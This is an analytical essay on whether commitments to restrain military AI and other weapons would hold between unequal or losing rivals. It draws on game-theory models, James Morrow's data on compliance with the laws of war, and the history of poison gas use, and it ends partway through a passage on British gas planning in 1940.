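# Whether limits on military and dangerous AI would survive between unequal rivals

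## How restraint between enemies is supposed to hold

States have often promised not to use some effective weapon or method of war, such as poison gas, landmines or sinking merchant ships without warning, and they have also promised to limit the size of their fleets. A restraint commitment is a public promise, legally binding or not, to refrain from using or building something that would bring an advantage. Governments have recently begun to make such commitments about artificial intelligence, mainly about its use in war. Once fighting has started, no court or police force can make the parties comply, so a commitment lasts only as long as each party has its own reasons to keep it. Those reasons can change considerably when one party is much stronger than the other.

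Suppose two rivals have promised that AI will not launch major attacks by itself. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to something close to this in November 2026, according to the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Now suppose two such rivals go to war and one starts to lose. Its officers cannot approve strikes fast enough to stop the enemy's advance, but they already have an AI system that could choose and launch strikes without them. Whether the losing side keeps its promise depends on what it would gain by breaking it, how the enemy could respond, and whether it expects to still be fighting when the response comes.

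### Losing, weak or behind

Rivals can be unequal in several ways. The losing side is the one likely to be defeated in a war now under way. The weaker side has less military and economic power overall, whether or not there is a war. The leader is the side ahead in AI capability, and the laggard is the side behind.

Military strength, success in war and a lead in technology often coincide, so people confuse them, but a country can have one without the others. The United States was far stronger than North Vietnam and did not win. In late 1944, Germany was losing on every front while it fired the world's only long-range ballistic missiles at London and Antwerp. A country could lead in AI but have a small army, or lag in AI but have a large nuclear arsenal.

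Different kinds of inequality weaken restraint in different ways. A losing side has little future left in which anyone could punish it for a breach. A side that is weaker but not losing may have a long future but no means of punishing others. A side that is behind in AI may be unable to respond in kind to an AI breach, though it may have many other ways to hurt the leader.

### What can keep a promise in place

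The oldest support for restraint is reciprocity, in which each side keeps a rule because the other does and responds to a breach with one of its own. Responding by breaking the same rule is called retaliation in kind. James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, modelled the laws of war this way in draft chapters for IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a seminar series at New York University. In his model, two states agree before a war not to use certain strategies. Either can break the agreement at any time, but both are then free to use the forbidden strategies.

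The law of war once depended on reciprocity. According to *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009), the rules applied only between parties with parallel legal commitments, and a party could stop observing them if its enemy broke them. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 moved away from this by requiring respect "in all circumstances", whatever the enemy does. Bryan Peeler, a political scientist at the University of Manitoba, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025) that governments kept thinking in terms of reciprocity anyway. When the 1977 additions to the Conventions extended prisoner-of-war status to some irregular fighters, the United States and Britain objected that those fighters had not guaranteed they would do the same.

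A side may also hold back for reasons unrelated to the enemy's conduct, such as law, morality or the habits of its own military. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro makes the case for habits in *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step* (2014), which compares submarine attacks, strategic bombing and gas, three kinds of warfare that countries had agreed to limit before the Second World War. Only the limit on gas lasted. Legro explains the difference by the cultures of military bureaucracies, which shaped what each state wanted before any bargaining with the enemy began. If he is right, self-restraint is an uncertain support, since an armed service that has built its plans around a weapon will press to use it. The motive can also be more practical. Morrow's IILJ chapters quote an American commander in Iraq who tightly restricted even non-lethal force because he feared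 that his own men's discipline would break down.

Third parties can punish a breach or reward restraint. Allies can withhold weapons, trading partners can impose sanctions, and courts can try leaders after the war. Legro, in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, lists the fear of losing political support at home and abroad among the reasons states hold back. This outside pressure may be a weak victim's most valuable protection, because it does not depend on the victim's ability to hit back. In the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026), Peeler argues that restraint can outlast the loss of symmetry, since states also comply to protect their reputations, alliances and future claims. But his examples are mostly prisoner exchanges, truces and humanitarian corridors, where holding back seldom makes anyone lose a battle. Outside approval may matter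 much less when a weapon could change the outcome of a war.

Rivals sometimes obey a rule because what it forbids is of little use to them, and an observer may then credit a treaty with restraint that would have happened without one. Morrow's IILJ model allows for this. If each side would lose more than it gained by breaking the rule, whatever the other did, they need no deal. If only one side would gain from breaking it, that side is unlikely to honour any deal. A deal can matter when each side would gain from its own breach but lose more from the enemy's.

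### The bargain in numbers

Game theorists call that last case a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each side either keeps the rule or breaks it, without knowing what the other will do. The best result for a side is to break the rule alone, which gives it the payoff T, for temptation. If both keep the rule, each gets R, and if both break it, each gets P, which is worse than R. The worst result is to keep the rule while the other side breaks it. Breaking the rule therefore gives each side a better result whatever the other does, so in a single round both break it and get P instead of R.

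Repetition can change this. Suppose the two sides meet round after round and each will keep the rule until the other breaks it, and never again afterwards. Let d be the weight that a side gives to the next round compared with this one. It is a number between 0 and 1, and it combines patience with the chance that there will be a next round at all. A side that keeps the rule can expect

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d)

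and a side that breaks it gets the temptation once and mutual violation from then on:

T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP / (1 − d)

Keeping the rule is at least as good as breaking it when

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The top of the fraction, T − R, is the immediate gain from cheating. The bottom, T − P, is the drop from the best payoff to the payoff after retaliation. If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the fraction is 2/4, so d must be at least 0.5. At d = 0.6, restraint is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5, so the rule holds. It fails at d = 0.4, where restraint is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7.

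Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but not certain. If each side expects the other to break the rule, both will break it, and that outcome is just as stable as mutual restraint. The sides need a shared expectation about which of the two outcomes will hold, and in Morrow's account a treaty provides it. His earlier paper *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) reports statistics consistent with this idea, finding that ratification by both sides strengthens reciprocity.

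### How strength breaks the bargain, and how defeat does

When the sides are unequal and the victim of a breach can barely retaliate, a world without the rule is fairly good for the stronger side. If its P rises from 1 to 4, the condition becomes d ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 4), or d ≥ 2. Since d cannot exceed 1, the stronger side breaks the rule however patient it is. The threshold rises gradually before that point, from 0.67 when P is 2 to 0.8 when P is 2.5 and 1 when P is 3. Once P is above 3, the stronger side prefers a war without the rule to a war with it, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma for that side.

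Restraint depends on the ability to retaliate for a particular breach, and overall power is a poor guide to that ability. Morrow's IILJ chapters describe the Duke of Savoy's attempt to storm Geneva in 1602. The Genevans captured thirteen of his men, then tried and hanged them within a day, reasoning that the Duke had not declared war and his soldiers were therefore common criminals. Savoy was much the larger power, but Morrow notes that the Genevans did not have to worry about retaliation for the executions.

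The prospect of defeat lowers d, the other quantity in the condition. With the original payoffs, P is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If one side has only a 0.4 chance of still fighting in the next round, its d can be no higher than 0.4, however patient its leaders are, so it breaks the rule. Even if the enemy can still retaliate in full, the threat deters little, because the losing side will probably no longer be fighting when the retaliation comes.

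Morrow also gives an example from the end of the Pacific war. A Japanese law of 1942 made air raids on Japan punishable by death. Colonel Yoshinao Sato later testified that the law was meant to deter raids by frightening the airmen and their mothers. On 15 August 1945, after hearing the Emperor announce the surrender, Sato and other officers at Fukuoka beheaded seventeen captured American airmen. There were no more raids to deter, and no further fighting in which Americans might retaliate against Japanese prisoners. These were local officers, so their act is weak evidence of what Tokyo wanted, but it does show how captors behaved when they had no future reprisals to fear. An American commission convicted Sato in 1948, and his death sentence was commuted to hard labour.

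The simple formula probably understates the danger from a losing side, because it treats d as fixed even though a breach that might prevent defeat would also lengthen the cheater's future. Leaders who expect defeat to cost them office, liberty or life may take a very large risk for a small chance of escaping it, which political scientists call gambling for resurrection. The winner's horizon can also be short. A side close to victory has little reason to fear retaliation from an enemy about to surrender, and in Morrow's data late first violations come more often from the winning side, according to Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War*.

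Each side has its own T, R, P and d, and both conditions must hold at once. One failure is enough to end restraint, because a side that expects a breach has no reason to keep holding back. Fixing one failure does not necessarily help with the other. For example, arming the weaker side so that it can retaliate lowers the stronger side's P but does not lengthen a losing side's future.

Third parties can help with either. If outsiders penalize a violator each round it breaks the rule, a penalty of 1.5 lowers the threshold for the strong side, with P at 4, from 2, which is impossible to meet, to 0.5. For the losing side, a penalty of only 0.4 lowers the threshold to 0.4, which is just enough. But sanctions that begin next year, or a trial after the war, come late for a government that may fall next month, and its leaders may expect the trial whatever they do.

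All of this assumes that each side can see what the other has done. In war, the enemy can mistake breaches by individuals or by accident for policy, and some breaches it cannot see at all. In early 1942 Japan told the United States and its allies that it would apply the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, which it had never ratified, with changes where necessary. The camps lay behind Japanese lines, according to the IILJ chapters, so the Allies could judge Japan's compliance only by what they saw on the battlefield.

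The obvious remedy for noise is to forgive a breach after a round or two of retaliation and return to the rule, so that one rogue officer does not end it for good. But shorter retaliation is a weaker deterrent. With the original payoffs, the threat of endless retaliation deters cheating only if d is at least 0.5. If retaliation lasts two rounds, d must be at least about 0.62. If it lasts only one, d must be 1, so any doubt about the future makes cheating the better choice. Rivals who cannot tell accidents from policy therefore have to choose between long retaliation, which an accident may trigger, and short retaliation, which may not deter cheating.

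### Where AI comes in

The AI commitments under discussion are of three main kinds. The first keeps force under human control by requiring a person to take part in the decision to attack. The second restricts or bans autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The third restricts who may build or deploy the most capable models, in peacetime as well as in war.

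Formal agreement has been slow. In November 2026, diplomats from the 128 states parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*), and the states settled for a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is still open.

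AI could make such promises harder to sustain, partly because software is hard to see. A drone that waits for a person's approval and one that does not may be the same aircraft with a different setting, and the wreckage may not show which it was. A cheater who hides a violation collects T in every round until the victim notices. If that takes two rounds, d squared must reach the old threshold of 0.5, so d must be at least 0.71. If it takes three, d must be at least 0.79. Noise also gets worse, because a strike caused by faulty software looks to the people under it like one that a general ordered.

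Software can also be copied quickly, so a state with one working system can install it on thousands of machines without building thousands of new weapons. This raises the temptation to cheat. If T rises to 7 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. But a victim with comparable software can deploy its response just as fast, which keeps the cheater's P low. The two effects may roughly cancel between equals, but not when the victim is a laggard with no comparable software to copy.

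Finally, a military can switch software on in the middle of a war, whereas a battleship took years to build and rivals could watch its construction. If the two sides promise only not to use a system, both may keep it finished and tested throughout peacetime. Breakout time, the interval between the start of a breach and the point where it yields a decisive advantage, could then be very short. A losing side could keep its promise until it most wanted to break it, then do so without warning. An equally equipped enemy could retaliate at once, which should deter a side that expects to go on fighting but will do much less to deter one that expects to be beaten within the week.

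## What a century of wars shows about winners, losers and broken rules

The prisoner's dilemma implies that a much stronger side and a side facing defeat should both be bad at keeping wartime rules. James Morrow collected data that allow a partial test. He and a team of research assistants, chiefly Hyeran Jo, rated how states behaved in interstate wars from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. His results suggest that states quickly answer breaches with breaches of their own, and that inequality does less harm than the theory implies. Some of the evidence about inequality looks weaker, however, when aerial bombing is separated from everything else.

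### How Morrow rated the wars

Morrow splits each war into pairs of enemies that fought each other. Pairing every Allied state with every Central Power would give 44 pairs for the First World War, since eleven Allied states faced four Central Powers. He drops pairs that never met in battle, such as the United States and Bulgaria, and merges armies that served under one command, so Portugal's troops count with Britain's. Each pair appears twice, for example once for how Germany treated France and once for how France treated Germany. Belanger's *Fear, Hope, and War* (2014), which reuses Morrow's data, reports 222 of these one-way relationships from 48 wars.

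For each relationship, the team rated up to nine areas of law: declarations of war, ceasefires, aerial bombing, chemical and biological weapons, conduct at sea, and the treatment of civilians, prisoners, the wounded and cultural property. It scored both the gravity and the frequency of violations from 1 to 4. Multiplying the two scores gives a number from 1 to 16, which Morrow reduces to four levels. Full compliance means no known violations, high compliance allows minor violations or rare major ones, and low compliance means frequent major ones. Noncompliance means major violations are so common that the rule no longer matters. The team also counted accidental violations, such as the Soviet army's unintended destruction of the National Museum in Budapest in 1956.

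Of the 947 ratings that rest on evidence, 41% show full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% noncompliance.

The evidence is often thin because armies conceal atrocities and falsely accuse the enemy of them, and historians have written little about some of the smaller wars. Morrow acknowledges in his IILJ chapters that a few ratings depend on a single sentence in a book, or on an inference. For example, if a side handed back very few prisoners after heavy fighting, the team concluded that it had probably killed many. Where they found nothing at all about one side, they usually filled in a standard rating, because they assumed that even disciplined armies kill some civilians and prisoners against orders. For chemical weapons, they recorded full compliance when the specialist literature reported no violations, because other researchers had already investigated most allegations.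 Morrow gives the better-documented cases more weight and reruns his analysis without the filled-in ratings. The main patterns hold in both checks.

A more basic limit is that each rating covers a whole war, so it can't show who did what first or how a state's conduct changed as the war went better or worse for it. For that, Morrow has only a separate, less complete list of when each side first broke each rule.

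### Breaches met with breaches

Enemies usually follow the rules about equally well. Morrow compares 1,066 ratings across eight areas, leaving out declarations of war because they happen only once. A state's level of compliance matches its enemy's in 580 of them and differs by more than one level in only 76.

Shared circumstances could produce some of this agreement, since a long and savage war may push both armies into the same habits. Because each side's conduct also affects the other's, Morrow replaces the enemy's actual conduct with the conduct predicted from its other characteristics, and still finds the link. The timing also looks like retaliation. Once one side has broken a rule, he estimates a chance of more than 40% that the other will break it within a day, and about five in six within five days. However, two armies that meet in the same battle may also start mistreating each other's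 wounded in the same week for their own reasons.

The best-known example is German prison camps in the Second World War, where about 4% of captured soldiers from the Western powers died, compared with 57% of captured Soviet soldiers, or more than three million men. Chilton cites these figures from Morrow's book. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners, but the Soviet Union had not. Morrow therefore sees a shared expectation of decent treatment in the West but not in the East.

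The contrast fits Morrow's idea about expectations, but it is a poor example of retaliation. Morrow dates Germany's first violation against Soviet prisoners to 22 June 1941, the day of the invasion, before the Soviet army had done anything to provoke it. He also writes that Germany had clearly decided that humane treatment was not in its interest. More than two million Soviet prisoners died in the first eight months, according to figures in Belanger, while German armies were deep inside Soviet territory. Germany chose to mistreat prisoners when it expected to win soon and had little fear of what the Soviets might do to captured Germans.

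States do not seem to retaliate for a breach in one area by breaking a rule in another. If they did, a state that treated prisoners unusually badly should find its own civilians suffering unusually badly in return. Morrow tested 28 possible links of this kind between one side's conduct and the other's. Only five met a loose statistical standard, when about three would be expected to meet it by chance, and two of the five were in the opposite direction from what retaliation would predict. A victim that cannot retaliate in kind may still respond in lawful ways that his data do not record, such as fighting harder or finding new allies.

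He also lists sixteen cases in which one side largely kept a rule while the other broke it badly. In nine, the restrained side had little ability to respond. Ethiopia could not bomb Italy in 1935, and North Korea and North Vietnam could not bomb American cities. In the other seven, restraint seems to have been a choice. Five of those involve French, American, Israeli and United Nations forces that kept treating enemy wounded humanely when their enemies did not. Caring for wounded enemies seldom makes a side lose a battle, so these cases are weak evidence that a state would hold back when doing so was dangerous.

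### What ratification adds

Morrow measures reciprocity by how much worse a state behaves when its enemy goes from high compliance to noncompliance. He finds that this response is 28 to 162% stronger when both sides have ratified the relevant treaty, depending on the comparison. (An endnote puts the lower figure at 26%.) The lowest figure comes from comparing pairs in which both states had ratified with pairs in which neither had. The highest comes from comparing a democracy whose enemy had also ratified with a democracy that had ratified alone. A democracy that is bound alone tends to hold back even when its enemy does not, so much of the 162% reflects the weak response of lone ratifiers. Morrow had already reported in 2007 that ratification by itself restrains democracies and makes no difference to other governments.

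These figures come from a model with two dozen variables. In the raw data, full compliance is only slightly more common under joint ratification (42% of ratings) than otherwise (39%), so the result depends on the model's adjustments. The adjusted figures may still be closer to the truth, because joint ratification is especially common in the areas where soldiers misbehave most.

How well states comply with the laws of war depends more on the area of law than on any treaty. They comply best with rules on chemical and biological weapons, followed in order by those on ceasefires, conduct at sea, aerial bombing, cultural property, the wounded, prisoners and civilians. Morrow attributes this order to noise, meaning violations that soldiers commit against orders. An ordinary soldier cannot use gas unless a commander issues it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. A rule on autonomous weapons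 could fall at either end of the list, depending on whether a unit in the field can turn off the need for human approval on its own.

In the four best-kept areas, which Morrow calls low-noise, both sides complied fully in 57% of cases where both had ratified (59 of 104), but in only 37% where neither had (44 of 119). This gap is mainly because states bomb cities more readily than they use gas or break a ceasefire. By Morrow's account, no state has ever ratified a treaty on aerial bombing, so all 80 of his bombing cases are in the group without ratification, and both sides complied fully in just 20 of them. Without bombing, both sides complied fully in 24 of that group's remaining 39 cases, or 62%, slightly better than the 57% with a treaty. Thirty-nine cases are too few to prove that treaties do nothing.

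### Strong states and eventual losers

Morrow scores each state's power by combining its population, industry and military strength, and lowers the score of a state fighting far from home. Relative power is each side's share of the pair's total. *Modeling Minutia* (2009), Morrow's technical companion to the IILJ chapters, reports how this share and other factors shift a state toward or away from violations. The units of these estimates have no natural meaning, so the table below, which is calculated from them, includes the difference between the best-kept and worst-kept rules for scale.

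| Change | Shift toward violations |
|---|---|
| From the rules on gas to the rules on civilians | +1.5 |
| A democracy ratifies but its enemy does not | −1.2 |
| The state goes from a quarter to three quarters of the pair's power, without joint ratification | +0.29 |
| The same change in power, with joint ratification | +0.05 |
| The state goes on to lose the war, with a quarter of the power | +0.36 |
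| The state goes on to lose the war, with three quarters of the power | +0.04 |
| The war is much deadlier than average (by one standard deviation) | +0.34 |

Relative power therefore has little overall effect. Tripling a state's share of power changes its conduct by about a fifth as much as the difference between its conduct on gas and on civilians, and even that effect nearly disappears when both sides have ratified the treaty. Morrow concludes that legal obligation restrains the powerful, but bombing also complicates this conclusion. When he drops the bombing cases, the effect of power is no longer statistically significant, with or without a treaty. The extra violations by strong states seem to have been largely bombing, which no ratified treaty covered, so we don't know whether a treaty would have stopped them.

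States that lost tended to comply less with the rules, and this pattern was stronger among weak states than strong ones. This fits the idea that weak states break rules out of desperation, but Morrow records only who lost in the end. A state that committed atrocities while it was winning and later lost, as Germany did on the Eastern Front, still counts as a loser that broke the rules.

Violations may also help to cause defeat. Belanger uses Morrow's data to test whether compliance affects who wins, and finds that complying more than the enemy probably improves a state's results in eight of the nine areas. The exception is ceasefires, where compliance seems to hurt. He argues that complying helps because enemy soldiers surrender more readily to an army that treats prisoners well, and neutral countries are less likely to join the war against it. Neither his analysis nor Morrow's can fully establish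 the direction of causation, since a disciplined and well-run state may be better at both obeying the law and winning.

### When the first breach comes

Morrow's formal model makes a surprising prediction about timing. It treats a war as a series of battles, each of which moves a side one step closer to victory or defeat. A violation raises the chance of winning the next battle, by an amount r, and costs the violator c. If V(i) is the value of standing on step i, breaking the rule pays when

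V(i + 1) − V(i − 1) > c / r

The left side is the difference between winning and losing the next battle. Suppose the ladder has ten steps, and reaching the top is worth 100 while falling to the bottom is worth nothing. Each side has an even chance of winning each battle, and fighting it subtracts 1 from that side's payoff. Standing on step i is then worth i². On step 5, for instance, the next battle leads to a position worth either 36 or 16. The average is 26, and subtracting 1 for the battle leaves 25.

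Now suppose a violation carries a penalty of 2 and adds 0.1 to the chance of winning the next battle. Winning that battle instead of losing it is worth (i + 1)² − (i − 1)², or 4i, so the violation gains 0.4i on average. On step 5 this gain equals the penalty. Above step 5 the gain is larger, reaching 3.6 on step 9. On step 1 it is only 0.4, because a side that close to defeat would still have to win many more battles for this one to matter.

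The model implies that if breaking a rule is worthwhile at the start of a war, first violations should come early, because a state has no reason to wait. Otherwise, the side that moves closer to victory should become tempted, so late first violations should come from that side. The stronger side is also more likely to break a deal in the model, because it is more likely to win the last battle and so escape retaliation.

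To test the timing, Morrow uses survival analysis to estimate the daily risk that a state which has kept a rule so far will break it. The results clearly support the first prediction. The risk falls by more than a third in the first ten days of a war and by more than half within a month. After a year it is about an eighth of what it was at the start.

Morrow estimates that a state has about a 15% chance of breaking a given rule in the first month and a more than 40% chance of doing so within a year, so more first breaches come after the first month than during it. The average risk falls over time, but this doesn't prove that any particular state becomes less likely to break the rule. Governments that never meant to keep a rule break it at once, leaving the more restrained ones in the sample, so the average could fall even if each remaining government were growing more desperate.

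Stronger states do tend to break the rules sooner. By the same estimates, a state with three quarters of the pair's power typically commits its first breach in less than half the time that a state with one quarter takes, and joint ratification does not measurably delay the stronger state's breach. Power has only a small effect on overall conduct, but the two results can both be true. A strong army usually enters enemy territory first and is first to hold prisoners and civilians, and its first violation may be minor.

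The second prediction, that late breaches come mostly from the side near victory, has weaker support. Morrow found nine cases in which the first serious breach of a rule came after at least a year of war. The violator was clearly winning in none of them. It had the upper hand in two, was at a disadvantage in one and was clearly losing in one, and in the other five neither side was ahead. Morrow acknowledges in the 2009 draft that its cases do not support the prediction. Chilton's review of the finished book, *Order within Anarchy* (2014), says that Morrow found support for his hypotheses, which include this one, but the publisher's summary mentions only that violations come early. The prediction is best treated as one without much evidence behind it.

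Losing does not explain the violations well either. The only clear loser among the nine was Serbia, whose collapsing army forced about 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners to retreat with it over the Albanian mountains in late 1915. Many men on both sides died, and it is hard to see how the forced march could have helped Serbia avoid defeat. The two violators with the upper hand, Turkey at Kut and Germany at Caporetto, had just captured large numbers of the enemy for the first time. They broke the rules on prisoners late because they had held few prisoners until then.

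Morrow examined seventeen serious breaches that came early in a war even though his statistics gave them a low probability. He judges that in at least eleven, breaking the rule favoured the violator even if the victim responded. In August 1914 France seized German merchant ships, and Germany could do little in return because the British navy kept the German fleet in port. In 1982 Israel shot down 29 Syrian aircraft over Lebanon without losing any, and could then bomb there without fear of Syrian bombing in return. France and Israel each had an advantage in the kind of fighting the rule covered, whatever their overall strength. The evidence is only suggestive, because Morrow made these judgements knowing what had happened and did not count the states that had a similar advantage and kept the rule anyway.

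### Gambling for resurrection

The ladder seems to give losers little reason to cheat, but only because it assumes that whoever decides on the violation also suffers the consequences. Suppose instead that a leader on step 1 expects defeat to bring him prison or death whatever he does. Retaliation and later punishment still do 2 of harm to the country, but he will not be around to suffer most of it, so his own share is perhaps 0.2. If he values victory as his country does, the violation gains him 0.4, which leaves him 0.2 better off and the country 1.6 worse off.

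The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke brought the phrase "gambling for resurrection" into the study of war in the 1990s. Hein Goemans later argued that leaders are most dangerous when they expect the same severe punishment for a modest defeat as for a disastrous one, since they lose nothing personally by risking the disaster. Morrow allows in the IILJ chapters that a leader close to defeat might break a rule because he is unlikely to survive to face any audience, at home or abroad.

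Even a doomed leader gains from a violation only if it improves his chances enough. On step 1, with a personal cost of 0.2, it must raise his chance of winning the next battle by at least 0.05. If he bore the whole cost of 2, it would have to raise that chance by 0.5. Most of the acts forbidden by the rules in Morrow's data would add far less than 0.5, and killing prisoners may not add even 0.05. This may be one reason his list of late violations contains so few desperate gambles. A forbidden weapon that could change the outcome of a battle would be a harder test of the rules.

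### Desperation and the killing of civilians

The killing of civilians provides more evidence of desperation. Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, analysed interstate wars from 1816 to 2003 and found two main reasons why states target civilians. One is desperation to win and to save their own soldiers' lives in a long war of attrition. The other is the wish to conquer and annex territory whose inhabitants the attacker sees as a threat. His main example of desperation is the British blockade of Germany in the First World War, which was meant to starve the country and, according to Belanger, killed hundreds of thousands of civilians.

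*Restraint or Propellant?* (Downes 2007) found that in wars between 1900 and 2003, democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 noncombatants, and that they killed more in wars of attrition. Downes's later book, *Targeting Civilians in War*, adds that governments become more likely to treat civilians as legitimate targets when the war turns against them. Morrow's data partly support the finding about democracies. Those that had not ratified the relevant treaty had the worst record of any group, and bombing explains only about a third of the difference.

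Further statistical work from the same period on the deliberate killing of civilians found no sign that treaties reduce it, even among democracies that had signed or in wars where both sides were parties. States killed significantly more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas and wars with expansive aims. Neither the type of government nor ethnic or religious differences between the enemies had an effect. The finding on type of government conflicts with Downes.

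Downes and Morrow disagree less about timing than they seem to. An army may shoot some villagers in the first week of a war, and its government may decide to starve or bomb whole cities in the third year. Morrow's survival analysis records the early shootings, while Downes studies the later decision, which may kill a thousand times as many people. Morrow's ratings for whole wars capture some of that escalation, and they show more violations in deadlier wars, as Downes would expect. But the ratings have only four levels, so campaigns that kill 50,000 people and a million people can receive the same one.

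The findings on treaties are harder to reconcile. Morrow finds that joint ratification improves conduct on high-noise rules, a group that includes the treatment of civilians, while the studies of civilian deaths find no benefit. This may be partly because his group also includes prisoners, the wounded and cultural property. A state may treat prisoners well in the hope that its own captured soldiers will benefit, but enemy civilians can seldom retaliate, and their government may be unable to retaliate for them. His measure also counts the absence of small abuses as better conduct, whereas death counts depend on the largest campaigns. If so, treaties may reduce everyday violations without stopping a government that sees mass killing as a way to avoid defeat.

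Downes's findings deserve more weight than Morrow's nine late cases in judging restraint between unequal rivals, because they concern deliberate government policy and cover decisions that leaders thought might change the outcome of the war. But Downes studies civilians, the least protected group in Morrow's data. States under similar pressure may find it easier to keep a rule when the victims of a violation could retaliate.

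### Outsiders and rebels

Much of the statistical evidence on third-party enforcement comes from civil wars, where one side is usually much weaker. A weak rebel group has fewer opportunities to kill, but also fewer ways to fight without attacking civilians. Chae, in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts*, argues that a lack of military capacity makes government soldiers more desperate, harder to control and less able to choose their targets. A weak side may therefore break rules that its leaders want to keep.

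Weak groups can benefit from restraint if it wins them foreign support. Across all civil wars from 1989 to 2010, rebel groups that spared civilians while the government attacked civilians were more likely to get a favourable outcome. Western governments and international organisations were also more likely to take coercive diplomatic action against a government that committed atrocities when the rebels showed restraint. But the rebels had to keep fighting until the pressure took effect, and outsiders had to be willing to confront the government. Groups disciplined enough to spare civilians may also have been better organised, which would have helped them with or without foreign support.

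## Poison gas, from the First World War to Syria

Armies have kept the rule against poison gas better than any other rule in Morrow's data. Governments have still broken it in several wars since 1925, nearly always against an enemy that could not retaliate with gas. Some governments kept it even when they were close to destruction, so gas is a useful test of how well a strong rule holds when a government is losing.

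### Ypres and the Geneva Protocol

In 1899 a conference at The Hague adopted the first ban on shells that spread asphyxiating gas, before anyone had developed them. The delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban mattered little, according to the political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald in *Norms and Deterrence*.

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry more than 150 tonnes of chlorine over French and Algerian trenches. The defenders choked or fled, leaving a gap several kilometres wide, but the German command had too few reserves nearby to exploit it. Germany argued that the ban on gas shells did not cover cylinders, and that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart with artillery. Both armies had also tried weaker irritants in the months before, so it was already unclear what the ban allowed.

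The front was deadlocked when Germany released chlorine in April 1915. Germany had the world's strongest chemical industry, and its enemies had no chlorine ready to use. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded one of the German armies, predicted in his diary that the enemy would copy the weapon and be able to use it far more often, because the wind in Flanders usually blows from the west. The British released chlorine at Loos five months later. In July 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs, and its enemies needed almost a year to fire their own in quantity. Germany's head start lasted months each time and never decided a campaign. By the end of the war, gas had killed or injured about 1.3 million people.

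The ban that followed owed much to luck. Price and Tannenwald describe how the chemical industry and the gas-warfare departments in the United States and Britain exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets. This frightened the public into demanding a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts recommended treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, ignored them and pushed through a complete prohibition. The resulting treaty never came into force, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol, which 26 states signed on 17 June 1925, according to *Force versus law* (2010).

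The Protocol prohibited the use of gas in war but left states free to make and store it. Many states also reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first or had not joined the Protocol. In practice they had promised only not to use gas first, and each relied on its own stocks to make the others keep that promise, while a country without gas had to rely on outsiders to enforce it.

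### Victims who could not reply

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Both countries had accepted the Protocol, Ethiopia only two weeks earlier. Italy had tanks and about 300 aircraft, while most Ethiopian soldiers carried traditional weapons, especially spears. *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009) dates the first reliable reports of gas to December, after an Ethiopian counter-offensive had blunted the Italian advance and cut some supply lines. Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas in bombs and later released it from spray tanks. The gas was especially effective because many Ethiopians fought barefoot and in light clothing. A Soviet estimate attributes 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties to gas, though no count from this war is reliable.

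The setback seems to have determined when Italy used gas, but *Proteste inascoltate* (Carnevale, 2023) shows that Italian forces had stocked Eritrea and Somalia with mustard gas before the invasion. Italy was much stronger and in no danger of losing the war, yet a temporary setback was enough for it to break the rule.

Outsiders soon knew about the gas attacks. Foreign doctors with the Red Cross described the burns, and Italian troops made some captured medical staff sign denials. Italy told the League of Nations that Ethiopians had used expanding bullets and committed atrocities, and claimed that the Protocol allowed gas as a reprisal for war crimes. The League had imposed limited sanctions over the invasion, but these excluded oil, and it added no penalty for the use of gas. Carnevale finds that the great powers opposed Ethiopia's request for an impartial inquiry. Britain and France hoped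 for Italian help against Germany. Italy officially admitted the attacks in 1996.

Japan gives a cleaner comparison, because the same army fought one enemy that could retaliate with gas and one that could not. Japan had signed the Protocol but not ratified it. From 1937, its forces in China used tear gas, vomiting agents and later mustard gas against troops who had no gas and few masks. In October 1941 they used mustard gas to hold Yichang against a Chinese counterattack. Franklin Roosevelt warned in June 1942 that the United States would retaliate in kind if Japan continued.

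Japan used gas against American forces in only a few isolated incidents, even while it was losing island after island. It was plainly willing to take other risks, since its pilots flew suicide attacks and its garrisons often fought almost to the last man. But American bombers could reach Japanese cities, and Japan had no comparable way to hit American ones. The difference was not due to a treaty, because the United States had not ratified the Protocol either.

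Egypt's gas attacks in Yemen in the 1960s also hit people who had no gas of their own. The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)* (2017) lists the attacks among the few substantial uses of gas since 1918.

### Britain and Germany, 1940–45

In June 1940, with France beaten and Britain expecting an invasion, the head of the British Army, General Sir John Dill, proposed spraying mustard gas on German troops as they landed. Britain had ratified the Protocol and reserved only the right to retaliate. One of Dill's officers objected that if Britain used gas first, some people would wonder whether it mattered which side won. Dill withdrew the proposal, but Winston Churchill took it up at the end of the month and saw no need to wait for the Germans to use gas first. The air force prepared aircraft to spray the beaches.

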